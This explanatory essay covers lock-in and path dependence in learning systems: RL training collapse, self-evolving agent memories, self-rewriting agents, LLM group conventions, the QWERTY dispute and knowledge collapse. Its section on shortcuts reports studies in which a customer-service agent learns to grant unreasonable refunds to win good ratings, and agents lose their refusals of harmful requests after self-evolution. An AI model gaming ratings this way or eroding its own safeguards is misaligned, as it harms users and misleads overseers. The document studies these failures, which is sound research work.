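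In Ding's simulations with one group of settings, the transition came at about 536 problems. With 584 problems, some runs collapsed and others did not, although they differed only in their random samples. Whether a run collapsed depended on the first hundred or so passes through the data. Ding also built a small network in which no parameter could push all answers the same way. It collapsed only when Ding added such a parameter. In a second network, a bonus for balanced answers prevented the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers settled into another pattern unrelated to the task.

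*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) fits this account. According to Ding, it found that training was stable with up to 128 problems and consistently unstable with 512 or more. It also found that a model trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong did not collapse, and that the model's scores on two other maths benchmarks improved. Evidently, a model can learn wrong answers to a few problems without damage to its general ability.

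Several methods slow or prevent these failures. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaks. Lin and colleagues reduce rewards while a problem's majority answer keeps changing, give small rewards to common minority answers, and skip some updates once a contested answer becomes dominant. Their method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, from 15.6% to 24.1%, and its average over four benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5%.

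*Co-rewarding* (2025) trains a model on a question using its answers to a rephrased version, and vice versa. This kept training stable, whereas simply adding rephrased questions did not. The method presumably wouldn't correct a misconception that the model repeats when the question is rephrased. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restores some outside data by giving tool-verified answers more weight in the vote.

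### Keeping several correct solutions

When a checker is available, the problem is to preserve variety among correct answers. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the distribution of correct answers becomes less even. In each batch, the penalty shifts part of the total reinforcement from common correct answers to rare ones. The table gives average scores over five maths benchmarks, where a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

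| Model | One attempt, GRPO | One attempt, with penalty | 64 attempts, GRPO | 64 attempts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

On the 2024 AIME, the penalty raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score with 64 attempts from 70% to 80%, a gain of three problems out of 30. An existing method that rewards uncertainty also reached 80%, and it beat the penalty with Qwen2.5-7B, 60% to 57%.

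The penalty's effect on the drift depends on how developers implement it. Let τ be its strength and Z the model's probability of being right. Under the exact gradient of the penalised objective, the log ratio of A to B changes in proportion to (1 − τ − Z) times A's lead. With τ = 0.2, the value in the experiments with the DeepSeek models, an even split becomes stable once the model is right more than 80% of the time. But the version that Lochab and colleagues trained keeps GRPO's subtraction of the mean reward. By the same calculation, the penalty then slows the leader's growth by at most about a fifth and does not reverse it. The slower growth may still preserve some variety, because updates stop when every sampled answer is correct.

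Another option is to change how the penalty measures the trained model's distance from the original. Suppose the original model gives two solutions equal probability and the trained model gives them 99.9% and 0.1%. The usual measure, reverse KL, is 0.69 and can't exceed that value, however rare the second solution becomes. Forward KL, which averages over the original model's answers instead of the trained model's, is 2.76 and grows without limit as the second solution becomes rarer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *The Choice of Divergence* that models trained with reverse KL or no penalty solved only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Forward KL and a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, gave better results than GRPO for both single and multiple attempts.

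Li, Galhotra and Cardie preserve old solutions more directly. Their method stores varied correct answers from the original model and trains on them again whenever they become less likely than they were at the start. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, this raised the average score with eight attempts from 45.4% under GRPO to 46.9%, while the score with a single attempt was almost unchanged. Both this method and forward KL protect the variety the model began with, including any bias in it, whereas the uniformity penalty aims for equal shares regardless of the starting point.

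Rewarding rare solutions has mixed results. In the same experiments, a method that favours unlikely correct answers scored 40.9% with eight attempts, below both GRPO and the untrained model, which scored 44.2%. In *The Past Is Not Past*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead penalised mistakes that a model kept repeating. With 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B averaged 84.6% with this method, compared with 80.2% under the best rival method.

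### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Researchers often compare a trained model with its original version by giving both many attempts at each problem. If the original catches up or overtakes, training has probably made the model more reliable on familiar problems at the expense of others. Li, Zhou and colleagues report this trade-off, but it is not inevitable, since Liu and colleagues mostly found gains over many attempts. Ordinary GRPO training raised the average score with 128 attempts from 75.7% to 81.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 75.6% to 78.0% for Qwen3-8B. It lowered the score of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 75.4% to 74.2%, though a variant called DAPO raised it to 80.3%.

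These scores cannot show whether training gives a model new abilities. A model that solves a problem on 0.5% of attempts has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 99.9%, even if the model uses a method it already knew. The scores also don't measure variety directly, because a model can lose all but one of its methods for a problem and still solve it every time. The experiments also used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters.

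A developer also cannot tell from a single trained model whether its narrowing is path-dependent. If the original model is clearly more likely to produce one solution, every run is likely to favour it, as in Lochab and colleagues' toy runs with unequal starts. Rerunning the training with a new random seed would then lose the same solutions. If several solutions start out nearly equally likely, different runs can keep different ones. A developer could check for path dependence by training several copies of the original model with different random seeds and comparing which solutions each has lost.

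## Agents that reuse and rewrite their own work

An agent can learn from its own output even if nobody retrains its model. It may save a record of each task and reread it during similar tasks, write rules and tools for its own use, or edit the code that runs it. Each task can therefore change what the model reads or runs next.

| What the agent stores | How the agent finds it again | Why an early entry has an advantage |
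|---|---|---|
| Records of past tasks | A search picks the records most similar to the new task | Later records imitate it, and the search then finds the imitations too |
| Rules and summaries | A search picks some, or all of them go into every prompt | It shapes the work from which the agent writes later rules |
| Tools | The agent looks for a saved tool that fits the task | Once a tool works, the agent has little reason to write another |
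| The agent's own code | Each new version starts from an older one | Its descendants inherit it |

### Copying past work

Suppose an agent picks one stored record at random, copies its approach, and stores the result as a new record. Its memory is then a Pólya urn. A record's expected long-run share of the memory, counting its copies, equals its share when it arrives, which is 10% for the tenth record and 0.1% for the thousandth. If the agent picks only from records of similar tasks, each record competes only with others of its kind, but the first record of each kind still has an advantage.

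Reinforcement is stronger if the agent reads several records at once. An agent that reads three and follows the majority drifts as the majority urn does, so one approach eventually takes over. It is unclear which rule real agents follow when their records disagree.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records in memory and worked through at least 1,200 tasks. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The table shows how often the agents succeeded under four storage rules.

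| Results the agent adds to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that pass a check against the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

To measure how far errors spread, Xiong and colleagues also ran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced its stored outputs with correct ones. The gap between the ordinary and corrected versions kept widening when the agent stored everything or stored only what a model approved. The gap gradually closed under the strict check.

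A simple model suggests that chance is not the main cause. Suppose the agent sometimes copies a stored result and otherwise works alone. If it stores everything, the share of correct records drifts towards its success rate when working alone, just as market shares drift towards buyers' own tastes when buyers only sometimes follow recommendations. Good starting records only delay this, though possibly for a long time if the agent mostly copies. Storing everything therefore leads to the same limit whatever the starting records, and at that limit the agent does no better than it would alone. A strict check brings in outside data and keeps wrong results out of the memory. The experiment compared different storage rules but not repeated runs of the same rule, so it does not show whether early accidents on particular kinds of task persist.

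Ye and colleagues traced one such accident. The map website an agent used to find distances between places sometimes failed to load. The agent then calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula and multiplied it by about 1.3 to estimate the driving distance. This sometimes produced an answer that counted as correct, so the trick went into memory. It entered memory at different times in different runs, and the earlier it entered, the more often the agent retrieved it later. Some of that pattern would occur without feedback, because the agent has more tasks left in which to retrieve an early entry. The website's failures also gave every run repeated chances to discover the trick, so runs may differ in when they adopt it rather than whether they do.

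### Rules and the records they leave behind

Many agents condense their records into short rules. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a bad rule can return after it is deleted. For example, an agent might succeed once without checking a form and write a rule to skip the check. It then skips the check on more tasks. Deleting the rule leaves the records of those tasks in place, so the agent may later derive the same rule from them.

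An experiment compared two versions of an agent that could write guidance for each task from its past records. One version saved the guidance for later tasks and the other discarded it. The table shows success on new tasks after ten rounds of learning, averaged over three runs.

| Model and type of task | Guidance saved | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
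| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Llama's 28-point loss on household tasks is much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 6.1 points with saved guidance and 2.9 without, so most of the harm is systematic. Saving guidance also increased the variation between runs in three of the four settings. This would happen if early luck affected later results, but three runs per setting are weak evidence for that. Discarding guidance does not fully remove the feedback, because the agent keeps the records of tasks that the guidance influenced.

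There is also evidence that agents often ignore such rules. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of agents built on 13 models. The agents consistently relied on raw records but often disregarded or misread condensed lessons. An early rule cannot lock in an agent that ignores it, so early accidents may affect later behavior more through raw records than through rules. Still, the losses that Wang and colleagues measured show that saved rules can do harm.

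### Shortcuts that earn good ratings

A single event can appear to change an agent permanently. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of a customer service agent's work and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

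This looks like path dependence, but other runs might have reached the same point at a different time. If each round had a 2% chance of such an event, 87% of runs would have had one by round 100 and over 99% by round 300. Chance would then determine when the agent learned the bad habit, but every run would end at the same wrong limit. Rerunning the simulation for longer could test this.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven models invented histories in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent had succeeded by reassuring patients and suggesting deep breathing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. No model behaved unsafely without the histories, but the average rate of unsafe behaviour was 71.8% with them. That rate fell to 51.4% when the prompt told agents to treat memories only as references. Because the researchers wrote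 the histories, the test doesn't measure how often agents would produce bad ones themselves.

Other changes weakened safety without any obvious accident. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of harmful requests, but only 54.4% after it had summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. In another test, agents first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could write a tool for it. They then faced a similar task with a security risk, such as an archive containing a malicious file path. Averaged over eight models, they handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time.

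Shao and colleagues also used a program that searches for better ways to organise an agent's work. The resulting workflow made three attempts at each coding task and chose among them. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the selection step favoured detailed answers, even to harmful requests. If a search rewards only coding performance, most reruns would probably move in the same direction, so these results fit convergence on the same bad outcome better than an outcome that depends on chance. However, they only compare behaviour before and after the search, so they do not show where behaviour would eventually settle.

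### Keeping an archive of earlier versions

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. A coding agent edits its own code, and the system scores each new version on programming tasks. The system archives every version that can still edit code, and any archived version can become the parent of a new one.

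The system is more likely to choose parents with high scores and few existing children. If a version's selection weight were its score divided by one more than its number of children, a version with a score of 50% and nine children would have a weight of 0.05, while one with a score of 20% and no children would have a weight of 0.2. This keeps an early success from dominating the search, and every version can still be selected later.

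Over 80 steps, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the best agent's score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Keeping the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate gains in this way.

Zhang and colleagues compared the archive with a system that always modified its latest working version. That system did worse on both benchmarks, because a bad change became the starting point for everything after it. A later change could still repair the damage, so this may not be lock-in, and 80 steps are too few to tell whether the system was permanently stuck or recovering slowly.

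The archive also let the search continue from versions that scored lower than their parents. The best SWE-bench agent descends from two such versions, at steps 4 and 56, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected them. But a score of about 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of six percentage points, so some drops may be measurement noise.

Early luck still influences a system that keeps an archive. If all versions scored equally and the system picked parents uniformly, the share of the archive descended from any early version would follow Pólya's urn. Favouring parents with few children would not prevent this, because each new descendant starts with no children and is therefore favoured too. Two runs could fill their archives with different designs even if their best scores were similar. Reruns take a long time, about two weeks each on SWE-bench.

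A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by a measure of each clade, which is a version together with all its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This can reveal a weak version that leads to strong ones, but it could also give a branch more attempts because its first few descendants did well by chance.

### Narrowing ideas

A system that tests its own ideas can only find improvements among the ideas it proposes. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to suggest changes to software, including a company's recommender system. Unlike the agents above, these models had their weights updated, using reinforcement learning that rewarded each idea according to how useful a verifier predicted it would be. The models' proposals narrowed to a few families of methods. Measures of variety in wording changed by 2% to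 8%, while measures of variety in method changed by 18% to 29%.

A better verifier made the narrowing worse. As its accuracy at ranking pairs of ideas rose from 55% to 67% and then 83%, the most common family's share of proposals rose from 49.1% to 58.8% and then 62.5%. Balancing the training examples across families made little difference.

Zou and colleagues attribute the narrowing to lasting differences in reward between families. For instance, changing a recommender's loss function can quickly improve its test score, while modelling a user's separate interests may take longer to improve it. Reruns should therefore tend to favour the same families and approach a single limit, regardless of early luck. That limit is the wrong one if the neglected families would have achieved more over time.

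The proposed remedy reduces rewards for families of ideas that usually score well, except for the best idea from each family in a batch. On a public benchmark, it lowered the top family's share from 62.1% to 33.5%. In a simulation of 30 rounds, it raised the total gain from 197 to 247 points, but the simulation's design favoured variety because it used up each family's recorded improvements one by one.

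### Conventions in groups of agents

Agents can also learn from one another's outputs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two random agents each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if their letters matched and losing points otherwise. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions, and the prompt didn't mention a group. The whole group settled on one letter with all four models tested, and within 15 rounds with three of them.

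Every group given the full alphabet settled on A, which individual agents already preferred, although all the letters were equally useful and chance alone could have determined the outcome. Groups could also favor some letters when individual agents had no detectable preference at first. When agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet were given ten letters that did not include A, they chose about evenly in their first interaction, but some letters became the convention much more often than others.

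Games with only two letters, M and Q, help locate the source of this bias. After one interaction, agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched their partner's and switched 97.3% of the time if it hadn't. If everyone always followed this rule, two agents with different letters would swap them, and the group's mix would never change. The convention must therefore come from how agents respond to longer histories. Those responses were lopsided. After one history of two mismatches, agents chose M 85% of the time, but after the same history with the letters exchanged, they chose Q only 45% of the time.

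In the games with ten letters, no letter was certain to win, and the favourites differed between models. Chance therefore still determined which of several stable outcomes occurred, but the model's bias made some more likely than others. With the full alphabet, the preference for A was strong enough to produce the same outcome every time.

Once a group had settled on a convention, it kept it indefinitely. Forgetting old interactions did not change this, because all the recent ones repeated the same name. Ashery and colleagues could overturn a convention by adding enough agents that always used the other name, and it took more of these agents when the model favoured the existing convention.

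### How much repeated runs differ

For agents that work alone, lock-in by chance is mostly inferred from these mechanisms. Few studies run the same self-improving agent more than once, and those that do usually run it only two to four times.

Ye and colleagues found that results on the GitLab tasks varied more between runs with memory (standard deviation 3.3 points) than without it (2.0 points). With three runs of each, a difference at least that large would arise 26% of the time even if memory had no effect on the spread. After three more runs of each, the standard deviations were 2.8 and 1.5, and that probability was about 10%. Over these six runs, memory increased the spread in five of the six WebArena task groups. With two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it increased the spread in 12 of 24 cases, no more than expected by chance.

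Task order had a clearer effect. Agents with ReasoningBank succeeded 56.3% of the time in the benchmark's usual order, which starts with easier tasks, but only 49.8% and 50.7% of the time in two shuffled orders. Agents without memory succeeded 54.8% of the time in the usual order. Both shuffles gave similar results, so one unlucky order cannot explain the drop. Early failures on hard tasks may leave worse memories, but Ye and colleagues could not explain most of the loss.

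Studies of agents that rewrite their harness (the prompts, tools and code around the model) report smaller differences between runs. *RRSI* (2026) repeated every such run once, and the two results differed by at most 1.8 points on any of nine test sets. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), scores for five methods of rewriting a harness had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.1 points over three runs on new office-type tasks. Scores for an agent that never changed had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so rewriting added little or no variation between runs.

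Other repeated runs varied more. *PAST-Bench* (2026) ran two versions of a personal agent three times each. Learning raised their scores by an average of 0.13 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.06 across runs. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 four attempts at each of six scientific problems. Gains from routine engineering were similar each time, but on one problem the largest gain required an unusual change to the training objective, which the agent found in only two attempts. The four attempts may have settled permanently on different approaches, or the two that missed the change may have needed more time.

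A small spread in scores also does not rule out path dependence in what agents have learned. Two agents may solve the same share of tasks but use different tools or fail on different tasks.

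## Telling lock-in from merit when history runs only once

A dominant option may have won by luck, by merit, or because a shared bias pushed every copy of the system towards it. Researchers can often rerun a software agent, but a market, a city or a population of chatbot users has only one history. If options A and B were equally good and luck decided, A would win half the time, whereas if A was better and merit decided, A would win every time. Seeing A win once therefore favours merit over luck by only 2 to 1. Ten separate histories that all ended with A would favour merit over luck by 1,024 to 1, but a shared bias would explain them equally well.

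### The QWERTY dispute

Economists have argued about this problem for decades, with the typewriter keyboard as their example. David claimed that competition had standardised the industry on "the wrong system". He argued that typists and offices reinforced each other's choice of keyboard, and that the machines adapted to the typists because manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply but typists could not easily relearn one.

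His evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system came from a rival layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments had reportedly shown that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They made the same case for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which describes four retraining studies.

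| Study | Typists retrained on Dvorak | Comparison group retrained on QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 75% faster after 83 hours | 28% faster |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | Took over 100 hours to regain their old speed, then improved more slowly than the comparison group | Matched typists, who improved faster |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 2.6% faster after 104 hours | None |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | At 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours | None |

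The Navy result is the outlier, and it has serious flaws. The report measured the Dvorak group's progress from the first test to the last, but measured the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start, by itself, cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Earle Strong, who ran the 1956 study, reported that Dvorak had conducted the Navy experiment. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong.

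All four studies retrained people who could already type, so they provide evidence about whether switching is worthwhile but little about which layout a beginner should learn. Suppose 100 hours of retraining makes a typist 5% faster. The typist then saves just under three minutes per hour of typing and needs 2,100 hours of typing to recover the retraining time. At one hour per working day, that takes over eight years. A beginner has to learn some layout anyway and would benefit from the extra speed from the start, if offices had the right machines.

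Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, points out that Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cite ergonomic studies in which Dvorak was 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster than QWERTY. Even an edge that small should help a product win in a market without barriers to switching. The blog review *How bad is QWERTY really?* also rates QWERTY as somewhat slower, but concludes that most people type too little to gain much by changing.

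An option can win because it is better and then remain through lock-in after its advantage has gone, as may have happened with QWERTY. On early typewriters, the metal bars that printed the letters tended to jam when neighbouring bars were used in succession. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would have used neighbouring bars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout. Later machines removed the jamming problem, but by then typists had learned QWERTY.

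Liebowitz and Margolis offer two further arguments that QWERTY won on merit. The first is that rival keyboards had a real chance, since a typist using the non-QWERTY Caligraph held a speed record in the late 1880s. The second is that close variants of QWERTY also took over in other countries, where its American head start should have mattered little. But a speed record depends on the typist as well as the keyboard, and adoption in other countries was not independent of adoption in America. Galbraith and Kay mention a typewriter sold in France that had a QWERTY keyboard in 1901 and the French AZERTY layout by 1911.

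Researchers can run a laboratory market several times to get separate histories. Hossain and Morgan (2009) found no lasting lock-in to an inferior product in such markets, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). In other experiments, the less appealing option has sometimes kept a majority when a narrow lead was enough to sway people, so the result depends on how people respond to popularity.

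### When lock-in does harm

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims that writers often run together under the name of path dependence:

- First-degree: early events affected the outcome, but nobody lost by it. If two video formats are equally good, it doesn't matter which one becomes standard.
- Second-degree: the outcome looks like a mistake in hindsight, but nobody could have known that when it mattered.
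- Third-degree: a better outcome was known and attainable, yet people did not get it.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only an avoidable error counts against markets, and that such errors are hard to find. By their standard, lock-in is harmful only if someone could have reached a better alternative at a cost below the gain. The standard is useful for AI systems too. If two copies of an agent settle on different but equally good tools because of their histories, the difference is not a problem.

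Deciding what counts as attainable is harder. The economist Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not already switched if a better keyboard existed. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) calls this kind of argument circular because it assumes markets correct their own failures. A change can be unprofitable for any firm that makes it alone but benefit everyone if all firms make it together. A company that runs a recommender doesn't face this coordination problem because it can change the ranking for all its users at once.

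What a learning system learns also depends partly on which options it tries. A shop that only ever charges one of two possible prices can't know that the other is better, though it could have found out by testing it. Whether its mistake was avoidable depends on how much the test would have cost.

David proposes a more modest standard for showing path dependence itself. A historian should find a moment when several paths were open, each stable enough that people who took it would not soon drift back to a common one, and show that whatever selected the path had little to do with the consequences now in question. Showing that the outcome was bad takes separate evidence.

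### Beliefs that return to their source

Language models may create a lock-in problem on a much larger scale. They learn from what people write, influence what people think, and then learn from what those people write next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop entrenches existing beliefs, including false ones.

In one mathematical model, a single language model advises a group of users who are all trying to estimate the same number. In each round, every user takes a new noisy measurement. A belief consists of an estimate and a confidence, which is one divided by the variance of the estimate. The language model combines the users' beliefs after multiplying each user's confidence by λ₁. The users combine the language model's answer with their own measurements after multiplying the answer's confidence by λ₂. Neither side corrects for the other's belief already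 containing its own, so both count the same evidence repeatedly.

If N is the number of users plus the language model, each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 users and both factors at 0.1, the product is 1. A tenth of each user's confidence passes to the language model, which adds up to ten users' worth, and a tenth of that total passes back to each user.

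If the product is below 1, recycled confidence fades and the beliefs converge to the truth in every run. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence grows only in proportion to time. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and the group settles on a value that depends on the chance results of its early measurements. Qiu and colleagues simulated 15 runs with the product at 1.1, and all converged to a false value.

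A false value may still be close to the truth. Under the same equations, if only the users take measurements and the product is 1.1, the final error is typically as small as if the group had averaged its first 42 rounds of measurements (4,200 measurements with 100 users) and ignored the rest. At a product of 2, the equivalent is six rounds. The group becomes far too confident in an estimate that may be quite good. A later change in the truth is the greater danger, because the group has stopped learning.

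The threshold also depends on how the language model combines its users' confidence. If it averages their confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means users would have to trust the language model more than their own judgement. Qiu and colleagues call their condition fairly weak, since 100 users need factors only slightly above 0.1, but they acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. Their mathematical model also leaves out fact-checking and anything a language model can learn without people.

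They then simulated the loop with language models. A hundred agents built on GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that could see the group's opinions. Opinions converged near one extreme or the other on all four topics. On one topic, the average opinion rose from about 0.5 to around 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 200 rounds.

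The prompts may explain much of this convergence. They described the authority as an expert, required an unambiguous stance, and limited each opinion to fewer than ten words. The agents received no new evidence about the topics. Even without those problems, convergence alone would not show what caused it. If repeated runs on one topic always ended at the same extreme, the model's leanings would be a likelier explanation than early luck.

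### What ChatGPT users talked about

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They predicted that the variety of ideas in users' messages would start to fall faster, or rise more slowly, whenever a new model version replaced an old one.

They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure, lineage diversity, takes random pairs of concepts and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If T is the size of the tree and B the size of that branch, the score is

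1 − log(average of T/B) / log T.

The measure is 1 when all concepts are unrelated and 0 when they are all identical. The main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

By this measure, the trend took a statistically significant downward turn at all three version changes with usable data. The other evidence is less consistent. Over the whole year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. At one of the three version changes, only two of six measures showed a significant downward turn.

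A further analysis followed the most active users (181 to 272 of them, depending on the measure) and adjusted for date, language and other factors. The next table gives the estimated effect of each model update as a percentage of the standard deviation of the variation the analysis left unexplained. The p-value is the probability of estimating an effect at least this large, in either direction, if updates made no difference.

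| Measure of diversity | Effect of one update | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, moral, political and religious concepts | −12% | 0.07 |
| Lineage diversity, all messages | −4% | 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity, without suspected automated messages | −4% | 0.35 |
| Depth at which pairs of concepts meet in the tree | −0.1% | 0.98 |
| Evenness across topics | −14% | 0.04 |
| Difference in topics between conversations | −14% | 0.03 |

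All six estimates are negative, but they come from overlapping data and are small at best. The last two estimates and the depth measure cover only moral, political and religious concepts.

Lineage diversity is also very sensitive to repetition. If one pair in 1,000 consists of the same concept twice and all other pairs are unrelated, the score drops from 1 to about 0.45. A modest rise in repeated requests could therefore look like a large loss of variety. More fundamentally, the score measures which concepts appear in messages, not what users believe. Two people who ask about abortion may hold opposite views on it, and a population could converge on one view while discussing as many subjects as before.

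Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They argue that most other possible causes, such as competition from other companies' chatbots, would change gradually, not on the update dates. But an update changes many things at once, and if a new version handled some subjects better or refused others, users would change what they asked about even if the model had learned nothing from earlier users. To isolate the loop, a company would have to compare new versions trained with and without recent user data.

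The researchers call for randomised trials, run either by AI companies or through a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. An extension could show how answers affect people, but not how people then affect the next model, because testing that requires retraining.

### Knowledge collapse

The economist Andrew Peterson described a related danger, knowledge collapse, in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024). He defined it as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). In his model, people choose between traditional sources, which cover everything from common to rare knowledge, and a cheaper AI source, whose answers stay close to common knowledge. What they learn adds to public knowledge. In the default simulation, a 20% discount on AI content left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as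 no discount did. People can avoid this outcome if they recognise that rare knowledge is valuable and seek it out.

The AI source favours the centre in every run, so the problem is mainly that the process tends toward one wrong outcome. Rerunning history would narrow knowledge in much the same way. In Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in to a false belief, different reruns would instead end with different beliefs. A fall in diversity is compatible with both.

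Later work has examined what might prevent the narrowing. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) finds that using a variety of models helps. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn from an AI system that tracked the population's average. The simulation reproduced Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off because fewer people learn for themselves. The paradox disappeared when people relearned for themselves after a copied answer failed, which brought outside data back into the loop.

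Filtering out AI-written text would not be enough. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article without further help. A detector would miss ChatGPT's influence because the journalist wrote the text, even though the list came from the model.

It is unclear how serious the problem is. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) assesses a knowledge-collapse model in which AI replaces the human effort that produces shared knowledge. It concludes that the risk is real, but that the main result depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which nobody measured for the model.

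### Tests for lock-in

Four kinds of test can provide what a single history lacks.

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the system with different random seeds | Whether chance changes the outcome | Whether a consistent winner is the best option | A full run for every seed |
| Change the early data | Whether early events affect the outcome, and how quickly the effect fades | How often such events occur naturally | Often dozens of runs with each version of the data |
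| Separate the users into groups | Whether the loop through people creates differences | Which part of the loop is responsible | Months of use, with less data per group |
| Estimate the drift function | Where the system could settle | Whether people will respond the same way later | Thousands of responses at each share tested |

Rerunning the system is the simplest test, but a few reruns can easily mislead. In the earlier example of two links, the worse one ended up permanently on top in 19% of runs, so three reruns would all have the same winner 54% of the time. It takes 15 reruns to bring that chance below 5%. Estimating the spread between runs also takes many runs. The estimated standard deviation is typically off by about half its value with three runs, a quarter with nine, and an eighth with 33.

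The spread between runs also needs to be compared with the spread that sampling noise alone would produce. Suppose an operator measures how often each of ten copies chooses option A in its last 400 outputs. If the true share is near one half, sampling noise alone gives the measured shares a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. If their observed standard deviation is 10 points, about 94% of the variance reflects real differences between the copies.

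Those differences may still be temporary, so the operator should follow each copy over time. If one copy moves across the whole range that the ten copies cover, the system is not locked in. If each copy stays near its own value and the gaps between copies remain constant, lock-in is more likely. Slowly shrinking gaps suggest that the copies are converging on the same value, though perhaps too slowly to matter.

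An operator who cannot do many full reruns can save the system at several points and run a few copies from each. The earliest save point from which copies no longer diverge shows when chance stopped affecting the outcome. In a Pólya urn, for example, copies that branch off after 98 draws end up far closer together than copies that branch off at the start.

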